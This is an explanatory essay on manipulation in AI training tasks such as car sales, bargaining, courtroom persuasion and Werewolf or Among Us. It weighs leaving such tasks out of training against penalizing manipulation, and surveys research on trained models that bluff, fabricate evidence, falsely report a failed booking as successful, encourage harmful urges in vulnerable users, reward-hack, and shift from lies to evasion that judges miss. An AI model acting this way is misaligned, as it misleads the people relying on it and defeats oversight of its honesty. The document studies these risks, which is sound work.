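# Manipulation in AI training tasks: leaving the tasks out or penalizing the behaviour

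## The tasks in question and the two options

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained partly on tasks with a scoring rule. In many of these tasks the model works alone, for example to repair a program or solve an equation, and a test checks the answer. In a contested task, the score depends on what another party believes or chooses, such as whether a customer buys, what price a supplier accepts or whom the other players in a game accuse. Contested tasks can teach a model to bargain and argue well, but they can also teach it to manipulate, because a lie that leads to a sale may score as high as an honest pitch. To prevent this, a developer can leave contested tasks out of training, or keep them and subtract reward when the model manipulates.

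For example, a model might be trained to sell a used car. Its instructions include the fact that the gearbox slips once the engine is warm. The buyer, a second model, isn't given this fact and can't test-drive the car. After the two exchange messages for a few turns, a program gives the seller 1 point if the buyer signed and 0 if not.

Reinforcement learning uses those points to change the model. The model plays the scene many times, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the kind of thing it wrote in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and the kind of thing it wrote in low-scoring attempts less likely. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had their model make 16 attempts at each of 64 grocery-bargaining scenarios in every training step. They ranked the 16 by profit, and an attempt's rank decided how strongly, and in which direction,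 it changed the model. Nobody shows the model how to sell during this procedure, so it shifts towards whatever tactics earned more profit.

The car score is an outcome-only reward, which means it counts the result and ignores how the model got there. A seller that admits the gearbox problem, takes $400 off and gets the signature earns 1 point, and so does one that gets the signature by calling the gearbox new. Telling the two apart requires a judge, which is a model, rule or person that decides whether conduct counts as manipulation. A manipulation penalty is an amount the training program subtracts from the reward when the judge finds manipulation.

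The judge needs facts that the buyer lacks, because a judge that knows nothing about the gearbox will pass a seller that keeps quiet about it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the full transcript and both sides' secret price limits. They used it only to measure honesty, and its ratings had no effect on the reward.

### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion means influencing what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a similarly broad sense and distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the other person's decision-making. Many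 philosophers would also include pressure, so a workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts the other party's judgement through deception, pressure or playing on a weakness. Deception, one form of manipulation, is causing a false belief that the speaker does not share.

The last condition matters for language models because they often make false statements by mistake, as when a seller garbles the mileage. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) check whether an invented claim was a mistake by showing it to the model again and asking whether it is true. This test doesn't require settling whether a model has beliefs in the full sense; Miceli-Barone and colleagues say in a footnote that they use words such as "lying" as metaphors.

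Examples of what the car seller might write show how the terms differ. "The timing belt is new, and the price is $300 below the usual for this model" is rational persuasion if it is true, no matter how much the seller gains from it.

A car seller who praises the belt, the tyres and the single careful owner but leaves out the faulty gearbox says only true things, yet gives the buyer a false picture. Researchers treat this case differently. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, but in a group that they rate as an intermediate risk, below outright deception. The judge in *Used Car Salesbots?* scores honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2, the neutral midpoint, is withholding information without lying. The car seller would get a 1 or a 2, depending on how the judge interpreted the praise. Under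 the judge's instructions in *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, only a false statement of concrete fact counts as a lie, so the omission would not. In a courtroom task from *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the prompt explicitly allows the prosecutor to omit evidence or offer misleading interpretations of it, so a model that leaves out exculpatory evidence is acting within its instructions.

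If a seller says "Another buyer is coming at four" and no such buyer exists, the sentence is both deception and pressure, and *PieArena* would count it as a lie. If the other buyer does exist, the sentence is useful information. Pressure doesn't require falsehood. A seller that asks for the signature eleven times, or makes the buyer feel guilty for wasting its afternoon, has hidden nothing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes both nagging and guilt trips among its everyday examples of manipulation.

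A poker player who bets heavily on a worthless hand is practising deception by the definition above, because the bet causes a false belief that the player does not share. Hardly anyone objects, because the rules permit bluffing and the other players agreed to those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it reasonable to think that misdirection in games is not wrong at all and so needs no excuse. Whether the same words are fair can therefore depend on the setting, so a judge needs to know what the setting is.

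Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation that would settle the hard cases. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, and others define it as trickery. Neither definition easily covers a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Defining manipulation as pressure covers the nagging but not a quiet piece of misdirection. A definition could include either trickery or pressure, but it would not explain why one word covers both. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia entry discusses, argues that no clear boundary exists. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher in the entry, suggests a more practical approach. She says that for many purposes it is enough to name the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem.

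Researchers who train models do something similar when they list strategies. Wei and colleagues use a list of 42, of which they class 31 as aligned (roughly, acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, for instance through false promises or rumours, and seven are coercive, such as making threats or impersonating an authority. These classifications are open to dispute. Wei and colleagues class anchoring, the use of an opening figure to make later ones look reasonable, as aligned. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as a cognitive bias through which a model can steer a user's decision, and give it the same risk rating as cherry-picking.

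*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) takes a different approach, which considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives differ from the other three because one can examine them before the model writes anything. For example, a car seller who is rewarded only if the buyer signs has an incentive to change the buyer's mind by any means that works.

Penalizing manipulation requires a judge to decide which sentences in a conversation are manipulative. Leaving tasks out requires a coarser distinction, between tasks that are contested and tasks that aren't. This spares the developer from judging individual sentences, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether a simulated shop counts as a contested task if the model mostly orders stock and only occasionally haggles with a supplier.

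### Four families of task

In negotiation, both parties gain from a deal and compete over how to split the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00, so any price in between leaves both better off. In each round of their game, both sides name a price and send a message, and they trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. The seller's reward is the price minus its own limit, as a share of the $1.00 gap between the two limits, or zero if the negotiation fails. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) has the parties take turns for up to 12 rounds and gives the seller a fixed penalty if no deal closes. A program computes the reward from the recorded offers, and no judge reads the conversation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning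 with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the buyer instead. Against a seller that used insults to discourage haggling, the trained buyer scored 0.50 on the paper's measure of bargaining success, compared with 0.24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gives some idea of why developers want this training.

Sales tasks put more weight on the product and the customer. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), one seller with a catalogue faces several buyers whose private valuations it cannot see. An item that costs the seller $55.99 may be worth $122.97 to one of them. The reward is a single number at the end. The design includes a penalty of −1, but only for actions unrelated to honesty: quoting a price below cost, targeting a buyer who is no longer active, offering an item that is no longer available or breaking the message format. House Showing, a game that Wei and colleagues use for testing, is closer to the car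 example. In it, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and the experimenters know the truth about five of the house's features.

Open persuasion tasks score a model on how far it shifts a belief, and nothing is traded. Wei and colleagues built their main task from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model acts as prosecutor with a fixed set of evidence, and a second model plays a juror who reports a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.7 earns 0.6, whether it persuaded the juror with the evidence or with something it made up. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses a similar setup. The receiver stays fixed while the sender learns, and a message that fails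 to improve on the starting point earns a negative reward.

Hidden-role games differ from the other families of tasks. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, all the players talk and then vote someone out, and the wolves win by surviving the votes. Mafia, Avalon and Among Us are variations on this idea. The rules guarantee that some players know things the others do not, which is why *AVCORP* (2026) calls such games natural testbeds for studying deception. Researchers also use them for training. *Lies We Can See* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the methods applied to them, and *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) is a recent example.

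The car seller can disclose the gearbox, lower the price and still get the signature. The rice seller can split the dollar, and the prosecutor can win on strong evidence. Honesty will not win every time in those tasks, since some buyers walk away from a bad gearbox at any price and some defendants are innocent. A wolf, however, is assigned to deceive and loses by admitting to being a wolf. A penalty for all deception would therefore remove the game, so a developer who wants to keep it has to either allow the lies that the rules permit or train only the players on the honest side.

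Playing only the honest side is at least feasible. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) presents GRAIL, an Avalon agent that plays only for the Good side and detects deception without producing any. It won 67% of its games against novice human players. But GRAIL pairs a language model with a separate calculation of who probably holds which role, so its win rate is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning on the honest side would teach. The Good side of Avalon is also not entirely honest, because one of its characters, Merlin, knows who the evil players are and has to hide it. GRAIL's designers left such roles for later work.

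### Exclusion and penalty

Exclusion means leaving contested tasks out of reinforcement learning altogether. Texts about lying can stay in the data for the earlier stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text includes novels about con artists, sales manuals, trial records and poker guides. The model will still haggle if a user asks, but it has never been rewarded for winning. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took roughly this route when it dropped business-skills training from Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that the training had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7.

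The penalty option keeps the contested tasks but subtracts an amount from the model's outcome reward for any manipulation the judge finds. With a large enough penalty, the seller that calls the gearbox new scores lower than the one that admits the fault. This option does not include penalties for breaking the rules of the task, like the one in *Learning to Sell*, or prompts that ask the model to be honest. A developer can also combine the two options, for example by dropping Werewolf and keeping car sales with a penalty.

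The choice between leaving these tasks out and penalizing manipulation in them depends on three questions. The first is how much skill a model loses without the tasks. A model that has never bargained for reward may give money away or fall for a swindler, unless other training teaches it the same lessons. The second is whether penalties lead to concealment, which is continued manipulation in a form that the judge does not catch. For example, a model acting as a seller may stop lying about the gearbox but learn to steer the conversation away from it. The third is whether a developer that leaves the tasks out can compete with rivals that include them.

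## How rewards for winning come to favour manipulation

An outcome-only reward depends only on the other party's decision, such as whether to sign. If lies get signatures more often than honest pitches do, training on this reward makes lying more common, even though it never rewards lying directly.

### The arithmetic of a sale

Some invented numbers for the car with the slipping gearbox show how this happens. Suppose a seller that admits the fault makes the sale 40% of the time, a seller that hides it does so 70% of the time, and the model at first hides it in only 10 of every 100 attempts. Its 90 honest attempts bring in 36 sales and its 10 dishonest ones bring in 7, so the average score is 0.43.

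Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of its group. Here a sale counts as 0.57 above the average and a failed pitch as 0.43 below it. The honest attempts add up to 36 × 0.57 − 54 × 0.43, or −2.7, and the dishonest ones to 7 × 0.57 − 3 × 0.43, or +2.7. Training therefore makes the model slightly more likely to hide the fault and slightly less likely to admit it, even though the honest pitches brought in most of the sales. In the next round the model hides the fault more often, which gives training more such attempts to reinforce. By the time the model hides the fault in half its attempts, the dishonest attempts' total has grown from 2.7 to 7.5.

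In general, if the model hides the fault in a share p of its attempts, the push towards hiding is p(1 − p) × (0.70 − 0.40) per attempt. This expression has no term for what the model believes or wants, so the shift requires no wish to deceive. The difference in brackets depends on how buyers behave. If most of them had the car inspected, hiding the fault might work only 30% of the time, and the same procedure would train the model to admit it. The difference also depends on what the score counts. If it counted profit instead of signatures, the $400 discount for the gearbox would reduce the reward for every honest sale.

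Because of the factor p, training can only strengthen a tactic that the model already tries occasionally, but a model that starts out well behaved can still learn harmful tactics. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 that behaved well in almost all their scenarios, and rewarded it for the approval of simulated users. Harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers attribute this to imperfect feedback and expect any other training method to have the same problem.

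They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, even when its reasoning included a plan to manipulate that user, and it rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but these examples at least fit the idea that a model can learn to manipulate without adopting manipulation as a goal.

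### Negotiation

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* follows a bargaining model through its training in unusual detail. The researchers trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 802 products with real Amazon prices. The buyer knew its budget, the seller knew its cost, and neither knew the other's figure. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and a program stopped it from selling below cost. When the two agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

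(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

Where a worthwhile deal was possible, the buyer's reward ranged from 0 if it spent its whole budget to 1 if it paid only the seller's cost. The buyer got 0 for ending without a deal and −1 for making an offer over budget, and no judge read the messages.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. It started by opening close to its budget, and in the first 12 rounds it learned to open far lower. Between rounds 12 and 20 its offers were so low that sellers walked away, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. By round 30 the buyer had raised its opening offers a little and the share had recovered. After that it lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking for longer, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

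The buyer's average reward on 128 products it had not seen in training rose from 0.01 to 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 0.40. In the deals each closed, the trained buyer captured 84% of the available saving and GPT-5.4 captured 44%.

The researchers did not measure honesty, but they published two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, which had a list price of $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then said truthfully that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." It could have gone $26 higher, and in its private reasoning that same turn it noted that even $35 was within its budget. The seller reasoned that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and accepted. The reward for that deal, calculated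 from the formula, was 0.79.

The trained buyer's claim fits the definition of deception, although many people accept this kind of bluff in haggling. One pair of transcripts can't show how often the buyer misstates its limit, or whether training made it do so more often. The buyer's opening plea that it was "really tight on budget" closely follows a sample line in its instructions, so that tactic didn't originate in training. The early gains also came from lower opening offers, which don't require lying. But the transcripts do show why this reward could favour the bluff, since the buyer that told the truth about its limit earned nothing.

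An experiment without any training gives a better idea of how much a model can gain from deception. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models negotiate a meeting time for their users. One model earned a full point if its user got the time they most wanted, half a point for an acceptable time, and nothing for an inconvenient one or if the two never agreed. The researchers told this model either to negotiate fairly or to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and ran each version 100 times for each of 18 pairings of models.

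Deception raised the average score by 0.29 across all runs, and by 0.28 when the researchers counted only runs in which the model had followed its instructions. With deception, the model won the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, compared with 2.7% for fair negotiation, and 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. With persuasion, it won the slot in 36.3% of runs, but 34.9% ended without a meeting. With coercion, it won the slot in 53.5%, but 44.7% ended without a meeting. That last figure may be too high because the researchers allowed those conversations fewer turns. The failed negotiations largely cancelled out the gains from persuasion and coercion. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn by themselves. But a model trained on this score would have the most to gain from deception.

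### Sales, votes and user approval

Similar incentives arise when a model writes for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote competing versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

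GPT-4o measured the side effects by comparing each message with the source facts. Training did not use its verdicts. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate in head-to-head contests with its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Gain | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
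| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, but the evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The rise in Llama's sales pitches amounts to about 3 extra cases among 1,024 products, and two of GPT-4o's three checks found the same rate before and after training. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts. About 17 were false before training and about 49 after it, and the checks agreed closely. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

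El and Zou conclude that optimizing for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", which is a stronger claim than these results support. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but electoral disinformation did not.

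The simulated customers seem to be a reasonable guide to real ones. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the figure for the simulated audience. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product listing didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the listing, so they couldn't notice the discrepancy.

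Williams and colleagues had studied the same problem a year earlier with users who rate an assistant's replies. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a poor rating when the assistant reported the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip, or to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book anything.

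In another scenario, users told the assistant about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the researchers made only some of them approve of encouragement. Even when this group was just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate a small minority even if manipulation would lower its score with almost everybody. It can't show how many real people approve of such encouragement, because the researchers designed the users.

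### Hidden-role games

Deception may or may not help a car seller, but the impostor in the game Among Us has to deceive. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia, Liu and Sadigh (2025) built a text version of the game. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote someone out. The winning side earns a point and the losing side loses one.

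It is hard to tell from a win or a loss which messages helped, so the researchers added a reward for each message. Before and after a player speaks, the program asks every living crewmate whom they suspect and adds up the probabilities they assign to the true impostor. A crewmate who has just spoken earns the increase in that total, much as the prosecutor in the Old Bailey task earns the change in the juror's estimate.

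The researchers reversed the sign for the impostor. In another invented example, Green is the impostor, and three crewmates each think there is a 50% chance of that, for a total of 1.5. If Green accuses Blue and each crewmate's suspicion of Green drops to 30%, the total falls to 0.9 and Green earns 0.6, before weighting. The reward therefore measures how far the impostor has moved the others away from the truth.

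In self-play, each side trains against earlier versions of the other, so as crewmates get better at detecting impostors, impostors have to get better at deceiving them to win. The impostors learned to answer accusations by accusing someone else and to imitate the way crewmates talked. Crewmates sometimes believed them, but still won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

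The crewmates also lied. Their reward for speaking rose only when the others came closer to the truth, but they often made up evidence to convince the others to vote out the right player. An invented sighting that shifts suspicion onto the impostor is rewarded as much as a real one, so training a model only on the honest side of such a game may not keep it honest. Sarkar and colleagues describe the crewmates' lying as potentially dangerous outside the game.

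Rewarding only the final result can also strengthen the side that hides its identity in hidden-role games. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model with 4 billion parameters played every part in Werewolf and was rewarded only according to which team won. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on three hidden-role games and tested it on six. When it played the hidden side, its win rate against the model it had trained against rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but its win rate against an unfamiliar model was 37.5% both before and after training. When it had to find the hidden player, it improved against both opponents. On the hidden side, it may have learned to fool one particular opponent without becoming better at deception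 in general.

Meta's CICERO, from 2022, was an early attempt to win a game of alliances without learning to lie. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate plans and can break their promises, at about the level of strong human players. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning trained the part of CICERO that chose moves, which had no direct control over its messages. A separate part, trained on human games, wrote messages to match the moves CICERO planned. Meta designed the system to be largely honest, but critics, including Peter Park and colleagues in a survey of AI deception, disputed that it was. They pointed to games in which it promised to support players and then worked against them. The reward for winning did not directly train CICERO's messages, but it still shaped its moves, and a promise that matched the plan when CICERO sent it could become false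 when the plan changed.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

A more resistant counterpart reduces what any tactic can gain. In the Amazon experiment, the trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when GPT-5.4 played the seller, and to 0.12 against a seller told to refuse almost every offer. But lies may still work on a model that resists pressure. Smith and colleagues also had models review proposals that should have been rejected. When reviewers turned down a proposal after a threat, they identified the threat as coercion 80% of the time, and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. Telling the other model to coerce raised approvals by 6 percentage points, while telling it to deceive raised them by 31, so training against such reviewers would teach a model to stop making threats but continue lying.

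Repeated dealings could discourage lying, but only if the reward includes the later deals. In the car example each attempt ends at the signature, so a buyer who discovers the fault a week later has no effect on the score. A seller that needed the same buyer to come back would have more reason to be honest, but it might also have reason to earn trust before abusing it. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) had models play Avalon repeatedly with memory of earlier games, and players gained lasting reputations that depended on the role they had held. Evil players often let the early missions succeed to gain the others' trust, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 75% of cases at medium or high reasoning settings and in 36% at the low setting. Avalon assigns these players to deceive, so the result is weak evidence about how a seller who wants returning customers would behave, but it does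 show that a longer relationship can give a liar time to build trust first.

Lying also helps less when the other party can check the claim. In Among Us, players can compare an accusation with what they saw in each room, whereas in Mafia they have nothing to compare it with. El and Zou suggest that real customers, who can look things up, might punish invented product details that the simulated audience in their study accepted. In a data-protection review run by Smith and colleagues, reviewers approved 48% of proposals backed by a false claim and 16% of the others. In a code review the gap was only 48% to 44%, mostly because the models found another way to mislead. Most approvals without a provable falsehood relied partly on statements about how the software would run, such as what traffic would reach it. The proposing model had no way of knowing whether these statements were true, and the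 reviewers repeated them as fact although nothing in the documents confirmed or contradicted them. Similarly, a car seller gains nothing by lying about mileage the buyer can look up, but can still gain by lying about a gearbox the buyer can't test.

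## Whether conduct learned in these tasks carries over to ordinary use

Carry-over occurs when a model repeats, in ordinary use, conduct it learned in a training task. The case for leaving contested tasks out of training depends on it. A model trained on poker does its users little harm if it bluffs only at poker, but if it learns to bluff in general, it may also mislead someone who asks whether a contract is safe to sign, and each contested task adds to the risk.

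### Two accounts of what the model learns

A model that has won many games of Werewolf by lying may have learned to deceive only in that game. It would then lie to other players but answer medical questions as honestly as before. Alternatively, training may have changed something closer to its character, so that it now acts as the kind of agent that deceives to win. Dishonesty should then appear in conversations unrelated to games, perhaps along with other bad conduct that training never rewarded.

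One argument for the rule account is that games are unlike most conversations. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to Solly, a program that learned to play a reduced form of the bluffing game Liar's Poker at an elite human level. Solly bluffs by making bids that misrepresent its hand, and these bids have no counterpart in ordinary conversation. But Solly can only bid and challenge, so it has no way to mislead a customer. The argument is weaker for language models, which use language whether they are accusing an innocent player, selling a car or advising a patient.

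### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the character account is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct produces many other kinds. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to answer programming requests with code that had security holes, which the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment*, a later paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), also describes the experiment.

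Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant writing it. Secretly adding a security hole to a customer's program suggests malice, while giving a teacher an example of one doesn't. If the original training had taught only a rule about code, it would not be expected to change the model's behaviour in conversations on other subjects.

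In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on honesty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and trained comparison models on sound answers in the same subjects. They then used MASK, a test that elicits a model's beliefs and checks whether its answers under pressure differ from them. In one case, a model assures customers that a product is healthy despite having information that it contains harmful substances.

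On the part of MASK that asks for facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On the part about disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

Their second test, DeceptionBench, gives weaker support. The model trained on severely wrong medical advice deceived in 34.5% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the model trained on sound advice. But the original Llama deceived in 26.9%, so part of the gap is due to sound advice making the model more honest. Training on severely insecure code left the rate almost exactly the same as the original model's.

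Hu and colleagues also report that a small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. When bad medical advice made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set, the honesty of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 25%, and Llama's fell by 8%. Llama's deception rate didn't rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 30.6% when bad advice made up 30% of the training set and 26.7% when it made up half.

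These models learned by imitating examples, whereas contested tasks usually involve reinforcement learning. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, is closer to those tasks. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The study found that misalignment could spread from such hacking in Anthropic's own production training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it also found that further training from human feedback left the model misaligned only in some contexts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a separate reinforcement-learning experiment in which misalignment rose clearly at about the time a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

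None of this training used contested tasks, and no score depended on what another party believed. Insecure code, wrong sums and hacked tests do resemble a dishonest sale, because the model does something that the person relying on it wouldn't want, and in reward hacking it also scores well by doing so. The closest experiment to a contested task in these papers is another by Hu and colleagues, in which a model talked to simulated users and was then trained on conversations and feedback from them. The model became less honest when 10% of the users were biased towards unethical answers.

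### What happens after training on contested tasks

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training either the buyer or the seller for its own profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, even though their method also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They measured honesty only in the bargaining game, so their result does not show whether the dishonesty carries over to ordinary use.

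He and colleagues tested their hidden-role player, Qwen3-4B, outside its games. The model had first imitated winning turns by stronger models and then learned from its own wins and losses. They tested it on 290 dialogues from AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers. In the table, a partial lie means concealing the problem or equivocating about it.

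| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on games of deception did not make the model deceive users more often. Its share of truthful answers did not differ significantly from the share after imitation. When the model did deceive, it shifted from flat denial to evasion.

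The same change had happened in the games. When the model played the hidden side, the share of its speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% after imitation to 7% after 240 steps, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Such accusations are harder to disprove. The model seems to have carried a way of deceiving from the games into the dialogues, which the rule account doesn't predict. The character account also fits poorly, because the total amount of deception hardly changed.

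The result comes from a single small model that was already dishonest in most of the dialogues before any training, so it may not hold for a model that starts out honest. The model also practised both honest and hidden roles, and He and colleagues trained no comparison model on tasks free of deception. The shift towards evasion could therefore come from practice in lying, from practice in arguing the honest side, or from reinforcement learning of any kind.

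*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports similar results in dialogues where a model has an incentive to deceive but is not told to. Training models towards answers that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying. Training graded on deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. The experiments covered only a few open models and a modest number of dialogues, so they could have missed a moderate increase in lying. The results still suggest that a developer who only counts lies could fail to notice that a model's lies have become more successful.

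Two other results are stronger evidence of carry-over. Anthropic found that business-skills training contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and Wei and colleagues observed fabrication outside the courtroom after training on the Old Bailey trials.

### Misconduct that returns on cue

The two accounts can both be partly right, because a model may acquire a broadly bad character that appears only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to recipes, but only when they mentioned the sea or fishing. It gave none when asked how to make a quick buck. When the same question specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip,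 8.7% were.

The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the figure was 22.3%, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

Contested tasks would likewise make up a small part of a large training mixture. If they had the same effect as the insecure code, a model could pass general honesty tests and still deceive in conversations that resemble a sale or a negotiation. Those conversations are ordinary use for a model deployed as a shop's assistant. A habit of lying only in situations like the training task is therefore more worrying when the model learns it from selling cars than from playing Werewolf, since few users will ask a model to play Werewolf.

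Later training can weaken such a habit considerably. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, only 0.41% of its answers to prompts with the Python formatting were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate without the formatting.

### Telling the model that the conduct is permitted

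Inoculation prompting is meant to let developers keep these tasks in training without the conduct carrying over to ordinary use. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted conduct or says it is allowed, then removes the instruction before release. In the car example, the instruction might be "In this exercise, say whatever gets the signature." The model is then following an instruction when it lies to the buyer, so the training should be less likely to make it lie in general.

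Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the idea with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without the instruction, but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training makes less of a general change to the model. In support of this, when models were trained on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the code's flaws prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that left them out did not.

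The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data. One kind contained only answers expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos". If models generalize from wicked acts to a wicked character, it is difficult to explain why this data caused any misalignment. Tan and colleagues propose that the model somehow interprets the answers as malicious, which would explain the result but is hard to check.

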